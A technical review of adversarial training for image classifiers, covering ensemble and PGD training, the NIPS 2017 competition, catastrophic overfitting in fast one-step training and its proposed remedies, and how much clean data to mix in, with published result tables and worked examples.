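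I think this theorem guarantees little for deep networks. They are so flexible that the class probably contains pairs of networks that agree on one set of images and disagree on another, which would push the discrepancy toward its maximum of 1 and make the bound uninformative. The theorem also assumes that the future attack is fixed in advance, whereas a white-box attacker adapts to the trained network.

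Tramèr and colleagues tested the networks on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 16/256. The last column below gives the highest error from any of 20 transfer attacks, made by running five attack methods on each of three networks not used in training and on all three together.

| Network and training | Clean error | Error under direct one-step attack | Highest error under transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
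| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

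For Inception-ResNet v2, training on attacks borrowed from other networks cut the worst error on transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0% and raised clean error by only 0.4 points. Inception v3 gained about as much, but its clean error rose by 1.6 points with two fixed networks and 2.2 with three. The third fixed network barely improved resistance to transferred attacks, so Tramèr and colleagues thought the benefit came mainly from generating attacks separately from the network being trained, and only marginally from the variety of attacks.

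Masking also decreased. For Inception v3, one-step training had cut the one-step attack's loss from 19% to 7% of the multi-step attack's loss. Training with two fixed networks raised this share to 13%, and training with three raised it to 18%. For Inception-ResNet v2, it rose from 8% to 14%. A two-step attack also became stronger than a one-step attack with a random first step, as expected when the gradients near the image are useful.

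But a share of 18% only means that the gradient is about as informative as in a network with no defence. Multi-step attacks and the random-step attack, computed on the ensemble-trained networks themselves, caused error rates similar to those of the one-step-trained Inception v3, which had almost no protection against multi-step attacks. Training on borrowed examples made misleading the attack a much less effective way to lower the training loss, but the examples covered too few of the perturbed inputs that cause errors to make the network robust. Tramèr and colleagues accepted this because they were defending against attackers without access to the network. Such attackers can use multi-step attacks only if the resulting examples transfer from another network, which they mostly didn't in 2017.

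### The NIPS 2017 competition

A competition soon tested the method against attacks that other people had designed. Google Brain ran it for the NIPS 2017 conference (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). Teams submitted attacks without knowing which classifiers they would face. The organisers ran every attack against every defence and scored each defence by its average accuracy over all the attacks. The budget was 4, 8, 12 or 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the final round used 5,000 secret images.

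The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 took part as a baseline. According to Tramèr and colleagues, it came first of 70 entries in the first development round, scoring 95.3% against 89.9% for the runner-up. The images were deliberately easy, and it classified 97.9% of the clean ones correctly. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network publicly, which let other teams compute attacks directly on it.

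In the final round, which alone decided the winners, the same baseline came 56th of 107 defences. It scored 77.3%, but its accuracy under the most damaging attack was 1.9%. The attacks had improved between the rounds, and the network was no longer secret. The winning attack, for example, used many steps with momentum (a running average of past gradients) on eight networks at once, including this one. The results don't show how much each change mattered, though the 1.9% fits the network's known weakness to white-box multi-step attacks.

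Most of the final defences built on the released network. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the winner, which placed a trained noise-removing network in front of four classifiers, two of them ensemble-trained. The winner scored 95.3% on average but only 11.8% against the most effective attack. The best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, came from the 24th-placed entry, which randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the released network. That network scored 1.9% on its own, so some of the improvement may have come from attackers not targeting the combination.

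Transfer attacks kept improving after the competition. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports an average success rate of 73.0% against the top defences and the official baselines, compared with 66.4% for the winning attack. Tramèr and colleagues added in a later revision of their paper that their best network was 22% accurate against an attack by Wu and colleagues (2020). The same network's worst error on transferred examples had thus risen from 27% to 78%. Ensemble training still helped somewhat against the newer attacks, but the original 27% error had depended heavily on the transfer attacks available in 2017.

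### Many steps from a random start

Mądry and colleagues wanted a guarantee that didn't depend on a list of known attacks. If the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause is small, no attack within that budget can succeed, whether direct or transferred. That highest loss is hard to find because an attack that climbs the gradient could stop at a poor local maximum.

This is why it mattered to them that the losses clustered tightly over 100,000 restarts, especially since the maxima were about as far apart as random points in the box. If some starting points had led to much higher losses than others, a single run would have been an unreliable estimate of the worst case.

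The one-coordinate example of a degenerate minimum shows how restarts can expose masking. In that example, FGSM always reached a loss of 0.2, although the maximum was 3. If PGD starts at a random point between −1 and 1, it reaches the maximum whenever it starts to the right of 0.1, which happens 45% of the time, and otherwise ends at 0.2. The final losses from many restarts would therefore cluster at 0.2 and 3, and the average training loss would be 0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 1.46. The robust alternative, with a loss of 0.25 everywhere, would now have the lower training loss, so PGD training favours it.

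Similar losses across runs don't rule out masking by themselves. If the gradient were zero throughout the box, as it can be after defensive distillation, every run would stay where it started, and the losses could still be similar. This is why the comparison with other attacks matters. With the PGD-trained networks, extra steps and direct access both helped the attacker, as they normally do.

The argument for the weight update has a gap too. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that a small step to reduce the loss at one exact worst-case perturbation also reduces the worst-case loss. This can fail when several perturbations are equally bad. Suppose there is one weight, w, and two perturbations produce losses of 1 + w and 1 − w. At w = 0 both are worst cases, and lowering either loss raises the other, so the worst-case loss rises whichever way w moves. *Extreme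 Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes this criticism to Latorre and colleagues (2023), who proposed combining the gradients of several adversarial examples. The problem is more than a technicality because of the many separate maxima with similar losses, although the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

### What training with PGD achieved

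Mądry and colleagues trained a standard CIFAR-10 network and a version ten times as wide, each separately on clean images, FGSM examples and PGD examples. All attacks below are white-box and can change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | FGSM after a random step | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
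| Standard, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| Standard, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 43.7% |
| Wide, clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks had no accuracy under PGD. Mądry and colleagues called this label leaking. The networks' higher accuracy on FGSM examples than on clean images supports that explanation, but masking would also produce the collapse under PGD. A random first step, which had exposed masking in Inception v3 on ImageNet, made almost no difference here, so a network can pass that test and still have no robustness.

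Transferred examples revealed the gradient masking. FGSM examples computed on an ordinary wide network reduced the FGSM-trained wide network's accuracy to 53.7%, far below its 95.1% under direct FGSM. The PGD-trained wide network had 85.6% accuracy on the same kind of transferred examples, close to its clean accuracy, and did much worse under direct attack.

With PGD training, the wider network was also more accurate than the narrower one, by 7.9 points on clean images and 2.1 points under PGD. On MNIST, the smallest networks could learn from clean images but not from PGD examples, and training on the latter left them giving every image the same label. Mądry and colleagues' explanation was that a robust classifier can need a much more complicated boundary than an ordinary one, because it has to separate the whole boxes around the data points rather than just the points.

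Capacity may also help explain why multi-step training failed on ImageNet in 2016, but the experiments differed in other ways. In the competition report, Kurakin and colleagues credited the random start with overcoming the tendency to overfit to the training attack, at least on small datasets. Neither paper separates the effect of the random start from the effect of capacity on ImageNet.

The MNIST results look much stronger than those on CIFAR-10. With a perturbation limit of 0.3 (on a 0 to 1 scale), the PGD-trained network had 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under 100-step PGD, taking the worst of 20 restarts for each image. No transfer attack tested reduced its accuracy below 95.4%.

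MNIST has an easy solution, though. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly black or white and only about 6% are between 0.2 and 0.8, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 removes most of a perturbation of 0.3. An ordinary network with rounded inputs had at most 11.4% error under a multi-step attack, close to the PGD-trained network's 10.7%. Rounding also destroys the gradient, so this figure may understate the ordinary network's error. Mądry and colleagues found that their own network had learned something similar. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each cut off pixel values below a threshold. Colour photographs have no such simple solution, so the CIFAR-10 result is better evidence about the method.

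### Outside checks, cost and the attacker

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested the CIFAR-10 defence of Mądry and colleagues as part of a wider audit. Its accuracy under attack was 47% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale), in line with the original claim. They concluded that the defence didn't rely on obfuscated gradients, and noted that Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks for masking recommended in the audit. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) still counted adversarial training of this kind among the few defences that nobody had broken.

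Athalye and colleagues left ensemble adversarial training out of their audit because it is claimed to be secure only against black-box attacks. They did include the cascade method of Na and colleagues, which also borrows attacks but was claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. That method computes multi-step examples on a first network, adds them to the training data, and trains a second network on that data with one-step attacks. The audit reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 15% at a perturbation budget of 0.015, half the budget used against the PGD-trained network. Making the borrowed attack stronger evidently doesn't make a network robust to white-box attacks.

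PGD's advantage requires much more computation. Counting the weight update, seven-step PGD computes eight gradients per example, while FGSM computes two. The 40-step PGD used on MNIST computes about twenty times as many as FGSM. This made PGD training hard to apply to ImageNet and led researchers to look for one-step methods that need less computation.

Ensemble training can need fewer gradient computations per batch than ordinary one-step training, because the attacks on the fixed networks can be computed once and stored. With two fixed networks, only one batch in three needs a new attack. But Tramèr and colleagues didn't store these attacks, and had to halve the batch size to fit all the networks in memory. Ensemble training also converged more slowly, taking about 280 passes through the data for Inception v3, compared with 187 for one-step training.

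Ensemble training made ImageNet models more robust to examples transferred from other models with little extra computation, at least until the attacks got better. An attacker with the network's weights can defeat it easily. PGD training partially protects against both kinds of attacker, but the wide CIFAR-10 network still misclassified more than half of the images under direct attack. Its protection is also limited to the kind of perturbation used in training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes this limit for PGD training in general, and Tramèr and colleagues observed it on MNIST. When they rotated each digit by 20 degrees before running a multi-step attack, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 65%, although rotation alone caused less than 5% error.

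## Why does gradient masking return suddenly in fast one-step training?

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on a one-step attack with a random first step, and its accuracy under 20-step PGD was only 18.0%. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter made a very similar method work on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (*Fast is better than free*).

They also reran the failed training method on MNIST with ten random seeds and changed its two components separately. They allowed perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

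| Random start, per pixel | Gradient step | Accuracy under PGD (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.15 up or down | 0.15 | 34.6% ± 36.1 |
| Exactly 0.15 up or down | 0.30 | 26.5% ± 32.5 |
| Anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.9% ± 10.4 |
| Anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 86.2% ± 0.8 |

The first row is the 2017 recipe. Its standard deviation is larger than its average, so some runs must have failed almost completely while others became fairly robust. The original 18.0% came from a single run. Drawing the starting point from the whole box helped most, and taking the full step helped only when combined with that change.

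It isn't clear whether the 2017 run included clean images. Tramèr and colleagues generally trained on clean and adversarial images together, but for this run they said only that their approach was similar to that of Mądry and colleagues, whose loss had no term for clean images. Wong and colleagues' algorithm trains on adversarial examples alone.

### A random start that worked

On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with a budget of 8/255. They tested it with 50-step PGD, restarted ten times per image.

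| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random point | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random point | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random point | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| Seven-step PGD | – | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

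They recommended a step size of 10/255, which is 1.25 times the perturbation budget, and described the method as being as effective as PGD training. However, their own PGD run did 4.6 points better than the one-step method. Their claim fits better with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training, but that result came from a different network and a weaker test.

The paper's best-known result is a network that reached 45% robust accuracy after six minutes of training, while the original PGD code took about 83 hours on the same hardware. PGD training reached 45% in 17 minutes with the same learning-rate schedule, low-precision arithmetic and network as the six-minute run, so most of the saving did not come from FGSM.

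On ImageNet, training took 12 hours on four graphics cards. Accuracy under PGD was 43.4% at a budget of 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255. "Free" adversarial training, which gets the gradients for the perturbation and the weights from the same backward pass, did about as well in 52 hours. Kurakin and colleagues had used budgets of up to 16/255, so these smaller budgets posed an easier problem than the one on which multi-step training had failed in 2016.

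The best evidence that this robustness is real, unlike that of earlier one-step training, is a test on two small MNIST networks with an exact solver. The solver checks every perturbation within the budget, so misleading gradients can't affect its result. At a budget of 0.1, it certified 96.8% of images for FGSM training with a random start and 96.7% for PGD training. The solver couldn't handle larger networks or budgets.

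### Catastrophic overfitting in a training log

Wong and colleagues found that networks like the two that ended at 0.0% become reasonably robust at first and then lose all robustness within an epoch or two, which they called catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a case in which, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before that, the average PGD loss had never been more than 1.05 times the FGSM loss, so the one-step attack had been almost as strong as the multi-step one.

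Anyone who logged only accuracy against the training attack would see a sudden improvement. Comparing training and test images, the usual check for overfitting, wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the network has overfitted to the attack and its PGD accuracy falls to zero on the training images too. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on one training batch after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy dropped. With the first recipe in the table, this produced a network with 38.9% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1%.

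Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network every 25 batches and found that the collapse took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. In a run with checkpoints 100 batches apart, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD began to fall 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, dropping from 0.79 to 0.32. Statistics recorded once per epoch didn't reliably show this warning sign.

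A weak multi-step attack can also fail to reveal the collapse. After the collapse, Pan's network had 86% accuracy under three-step PGD, but ten-step PGD defeated it.

### Gradients that stop agreeing with their neighbours

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere in the box around the image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this with a quantity they called gradient alignment:

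average of cos(∇ₓJ(x, y), ∇ₓJ(x + η, y))

where η is random noise within the budget. The value is 1 if the loss is linear across the box. It is near 0 if the gradient at the clean image is unrelated to the gradient at a random neighbour.

In the run that collapsed at epoch 23, alignment dropped sharply at the same time as PGD accuracy. PGD still finds adversarial examples, but the gradient at the clean image no longer leads to them. The collapse is therefore gradient masking, and training has reached the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) shows that a collapsed network can resist the full-size perturbation and still fail on smaller ones. Wong and colleagues also found that PGD's perturbations of a collapsed network lie further inside the box than usual.

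Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the same collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, so it does not require the flexibility of a deep network. One filter was enough to make the loss strongly nonlinear around an image.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds the missing alignment to the training objective.

1. Compute the FGSM example as usual.
2. Draw random noise η and compute the input gradient at both x and x + η.
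3. Add a penalty to the loss that grows as the cosine between the two gradients falls.
4. Update the weights on the combined loss.

Networks trained with GradAlign didn't collapse at any perturbation budget tested, and were nearly as robust as networks trained with ten-step PGD. This is stronger evidence than the log because GradAlign changes alignment directly and the collapse goes away. However, the penalty contains a gradient, so updating the weights requires a second derivative, and training takes about three times as long as with FGSM. GradAlign's success also doesn't explain why alignment fails.

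### Is the step too long?

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helped by making the examples more varied, since FGSM from the clean image only reaches the corners of the box of allowed perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner during training. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so a lack of variety alone can't be the problem.

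They proposed instead that a random start works by shortening the perturbation. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, and clipping after a random start leaves many pixels short of the edge. For a step of a times the budget, they showed that the average squared change per pixel is

ε² · (1/3 + a²/2 − a³/6)

At the recommended step size, a = 1.25, the typical change is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 for a budget of 8/255. At a = 2, where Wong and colleagues' random-start network collapsed, the typical change is exactly ε, the same as for plain FGSM. With early stopping, plain FGSM reached 45.4% with a step of 7/255 and 36.4% with the full step of 8/255, while the random start reached 45.6%.

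A shorter step only raises the perturbation budget at which gradient masking returns. In their experiments, a random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Success even at 8/255 seems to depend on luck, since de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found in *Make Some Noise* that random-start training collapsed at that budget.

The same paper also has the best evidence against the length explanation. Its method, N-FGSM, makes the perturbation longer.

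1. Add uniform noise between −2ε and 2ε to every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient at the noisy image and take a full step of ε.
3. Train on the result without clipping it back to the budget.

A pixel can now move by up to 3ε. If the noise and the gradient's signs are unrelated, the typical change is √(4/3 + 1) · ε, or about 1.5ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM. Yet the networks didn't collapse, and they matched or beat GradAlign in a third of the time. de Jorge and colleagues found that larger noise was essential, and that clipping hurt because it removed part of the gradient step and left a perturbation closer to random noise.

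Length evidently matters when the attack starts at or near the clean image, but it doesn't decide the outcome in general. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss surface was about as smooth after N-FGSM as after GradAlign, and suggested that strong noise smooths it indirectly. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) started from GradAlign and reached a similar conclusion in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*. They simplified GradAlign to compare class scores instead of gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then found that they could drop the comparison and keep only the noise.

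### Features that are too easy to learn

Other explanations concern what the network gains from bending its loss. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues modified the training images by adding faint patterns that indicate the class. These patterns help with classification but don't suffice for robustness, and adding them made FGSM training collapse at perturbation budgets where it normally doesn't. The experiment changed the data but not the attack, so the attack's step size can't be the whole cause.

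The random-label test by He and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because their collapsed networks could predict the label from the perturbation itself, an extreme form of label leaking. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares this to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that an attacker plants in training data so that the network responds to it regardless of the rest of the image. Here, the pattern comes from the attack used to generate the training perturbations.

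*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that collapsed networks had lost almost all the features that several classes share. This loss would be consistent with a network that has switched to classifying inputs by their perturbations, but it could also be a consequence of the collapse, since the measurements come from before and after it.

The collapse seems to start with a minority of images. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training images. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that when models were trained on separate subsets of CIFAR-10, those trained on images with large gradients collapsed first as the step size grew. Pan followed 1,000 validation images through the collapse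 and found that those with the smallest margins on clean inputs tended to fail first.

These accounts are compatible with the evidence on gradient alignment. The breakdown of local linearity has the best support as the immediate cause, since several groups have measured it and GradAlign prevents the collapse by preserving local linearity. But this explanation nearly restates the problem, because FGSM can only fail badly where the loss isn't linear. The feature account offers a reason training would make the loss less linear, and two controlled experiments, on planted patterns and random labels, support it. It doesn't yet predict when a given run will collapse.

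### Do the weights drift?

Pan disputes that the network gains anything. He kept a running average of the weights, which changed slowly and stayed robust throughout a collapse, and tested points on the straight line from this average to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting value, while PGD accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its starting value. He concluded that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift.

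Part of this flatness may come from the loss he used. He trained his networks with label smoothing, which spreads 40% of the target probability over all the classes. With ten classes, the lowest possible loss is then about 1.44, and a network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 2.30. At a loss of 1.8, a change of 7.5% is about a sixth of the range between those two values. FGSM accuracy also doubled during the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, which is hard to reconcile with a change that barely shows up in training.

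Resetting the weights may prevent collapse even if the explanation is incomplete. Pan resets them to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. He applied the reset to a one-step method that uses clean cross-entropy as its main term and two penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The reset can't rescue plain FGSM training, because the running average drifts too. Pan notes that with so few runs, the true rate of collapse with the reset could still be as high as 53%.

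His experiments are also the most informative about the clean loss. Half of the runs without the reset collapsed even though they trained on clean cross-entropy, while N-FGSM avoids collapse without any clean term, so a clean term is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent collapse. Removing the clean images from Pan's method lowered accuracy by about half a point in the best variants and led to collapse in others. But this also removed them from the penalties, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the clean loss. In a single run on CIFAR-100, mixing in cross-entropy on the adversarial images made no real difference.

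### Which remedy has the best support?

Other remedies leave the attack's starting point unchanged. Vivek and Babu applied dropout in every layer, at a rate that falls during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported that this gave about as much robustness as a random start. Vivek and Babu also proposed regularisers that penalise the signs of masking they had observed, such as a gap between the network's outputs for one-step and multi-step examples. Guided adversarial training, which Sriramanan and colleagues proposed in 2020, minimises cross-entropy on clean images plus the squared distance between the network's outputs for the clean and perturbed versions of each image. The attack tries to increase the same distance, which gives it a second source of gradient.

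Papers on these methods used different networks and schedules, so their reported results are hard to compare. For *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained over twenty methods under one protocol, with a budget of 8/255 and three seeds each. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's suite of attacks. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. LIET is a 2025 method that removes label information from the training attack's starting point.

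| Training method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, Tiny-ImageNet | Time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 min |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 min |
| Guided | 85.1% | 49.2% | 22.1% | 11.3% | 48 min |
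| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 min |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 min |

N-FGSM is the safest fast choice. It takes no longer than plain FGSM and does nearly as well as GradAlign or better on all three datasets. De Jorge and colleagues separately found support for it over a wide range of perturbation budgets. Guided training does well on CIFAR-10 but falls below plain FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet. LIET scores highest under AutoAttack among the benchmark's one-step methods on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and is about 0.1 points behind the best on CIFAR-10. Its success fits the view that label information in the perturbation helps cause the collapse. However, Pan and Yao are among its inventors, and the benchmark covers only one perturbation budget. Pan's reset method scores slightly higher still, at 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and 27.2% on CIFAR-100, but so far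 only its inventor has tested it.

The benchmark also understates the severity of collapse. Pan and Yao averaged the weights and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, so plain FGSM scores 37.3% instead of zero. Pan counted 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs in the published training curves.

Some masking may remain even after this selection. One method in the benchmark chooses a separate step size for each image, to prevent the distorted boundaries described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021). On CIFAR-10 it scored 51.5% under 50-step PGD but 38.3% under AutoAttack. For PGD training with averaged weights, the gap between the two tests was less than 4 points.

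## How much clean data belongs in the mix when the training attack is strong?

With a one-step attack, a network that masks its gradients can have a low mixed loss at any mixing weight α, so tuning α can't ensure robustness. Multi-step attacks make it much harder to lower the loss this way, and choosing α then means trading clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues used α = 0.5 without tuning it, and Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean term. Later experiments compared these settings under PGD, and one method gave the clean term a negative weight.

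### The clean share as the strength of a penalty

The mixed loss equals the clean loss plus a penalty on how much the attack raises the loss. For a small budget ε, this penalty is roughly (1 − α) · ε · ‖∇ₓJ‖₁. If this approximation held at ordinary budgets, training with α = 0.5 and ε = 8 should give much the same network as training with α = 0 and ε = 4.

Results in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* allow a rough check. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD, using either adversarial examples alone or an equal mix of clean and adversarial examples, and tested each network at the perturbation budget it had trained on.

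| Budget | Clean accuracy, half clean | Clean accuracy, all adversarial | Robust accuracy, half clean | Robust accuracy, all adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.1% | 89.6% | 69.1% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 88.3% | 86.5% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 84.7% | 79.6% | 37.6% | 41.9% |

The half-clean network at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 86.5% for the all-adversarial network at 4/255. The half-clean network at 4/255 had 88.3%, compared with 89.6% for the all-adversarial network at 2/255. The approximation is therefore within two points on clean accuracy, although halving the budget preserved slightly more accuracy than halving the weight. The table can't show whether the paired networks are equally robust, because they faced different budgets.

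The approximation can fail even for a linear model. The hinge loss is zero once the margin M exceeds 1, and its worst-case value is max(0, 1 − M + ε‖w‖₁). For an input with a margin of 3 and weights with ‖w‖₁ = 10, a budget of ε = 0.3 gives a worst-case loss of 1, so the penalty at α = 0.5 is 0.5. Halving the budget to 0.15 and setting α = 0 gives a penalty of zero, because the attack can no longer push the margin below 1. The gradient at the clean input is zero, so the first-order formula gives a penalty of zero in both cases, which is wrong for the first.

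In a deep network, the gradient also changes within the perturbation budget, so a multi-step attack finds increases in the loss that the gradient at x doesn't predict. Changing α therefore compensates poorly for training with too small a budget.

### Two classifiers and a threshold

Tsipras and colleagues built a simple dataset in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each label y is 1 or −1. One feature matches y 95% of the time, and each of d other features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

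With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature alone predicts the label correctly only about 51% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03y, which makes the sign almost always wrong. A change of 0.06 can't reverse the sign of the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1.

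Suppose, with rounder numbers, that classifier A relies on the weak features and errs on 1% of clean inputs and 99% of attacked ones. Classifier B uses only the strong feature and errs on 5% of both. If the mixed loss simply counted errors, the two would score

A: 0.01α + 0.99(1 − α) = 0.99 − 0.98α

B: 0.05α + 0.05(1 − α) = 0.05

B has the lower score until α, the weight on clean error, reaches 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96. Above that, A has the lower score. Raising α from 0 to 0.95 therefore leaves B as the choice, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.97 switches the choice to A, which lowers clean error from 5% to 1% and raises error under attack from 5% to 99%.

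Classifiers between A and B don't make the change more gradual. Tsipras and colleagues proved that on this dataset a classifier with clean error e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e, so its mixed error is at least αe + (1 − α)(1 − 19e). This bound is linear in e, so its minimum between e = 0 and e = 0.05 is at one of the ends, and it switches from one end to the other at α = 0.95.

Real networks respond more smoothly because image features differ in how easily an attack can reverse them, and because cross-entropy also penalises correct answers the network is unsure of. In the 2016 ImageNet sweep, clean accuracy fell gradually as the adversarial share rose. Still, the example is a reason not to stop a sweep just because two or three values of α gave the same result.

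### Too little data, or a poor loss?

In this dataset, the trade-off remains no matter how many examples there are. It's less clear that this is true of photographs. People recognise objects despite small pixel changes, which suggests that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore.

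In their experiments, the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depended on the amount of training data. With few training images, it raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and eventually became a loss. This fits the view of adversarial training as a regulariser.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) supports the view that the trade-off comes from a lack of data. It studies robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra inputs and a robust model then trains on these and the original data. The paper proves that this removes the trade-off in noiseless linear regression. It also describes a theoretical result for weak attackers in which adding data first widens the gap in clean error and then closes it. A gap that grows throughout an experiment could therefore still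 close with more data. These proofs don't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who assume different data, but neither kind of data is much like photographs.

The loss may also discourage a network from learning useful features. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (Zhou and Pei, 2025) considers images whose class has two recognisable features, such as a car's wheels and headlights. In its example, 60% of images show both features, 20% show only the first, and 20% show only the second. A network that has learned the first feature can classify 80% of clean images, and learning the second would add the remaining 20%.

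Adversarial training might not reward learning the second feature. The network learns it in a fragile form at first, so an attack on it can cause errors on images that the network could already classify using the first feature. With the constants Zhou and Pei use for illustration, learning the second feature lowers clean training error by 0.20 but raises robust training error by about 0.15, so training on adversarial examples alone would discourage it. Adding a clean term with weight α would reverse this once 0.20α exceeds 0.15(1 − α), at an α of about 0.42. The threshold depends on constants chosen by hand, but the calculation shows how clean examples could help a network learn a feature that it could later use robustly.

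### Clean images under PGD training

On CIFAR-10, replacing half the adversarial examples with clean ones mostly traded robust accuracy for clean accuracy. In the runs by Tsipras and colleagues at 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.4. Summers and Dinneen (2019) found a similar tradeoff in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, where setting α to 0 lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points and raised robust accuracy by about the same amount. The tradeoff was less even on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 (on the 0 to 1 scale), where the half-clean network of Tsipras and colleagues gained 1.8 points of clean accuracy and lost only 0.4 under attack.

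Clean images reduced robustness far more in Xie and Yuille's ImageNet experiment, reported in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. They trained 152-layer networks using 30-step PGD with perturbations of up to 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. At α = 0.5, accuracy under a 2,000-step attack was 20.9%. As they removed more of the clean images from each batch while keeping the adversarial ones, that accuracy rose, reaching 39.2% with no clean images.

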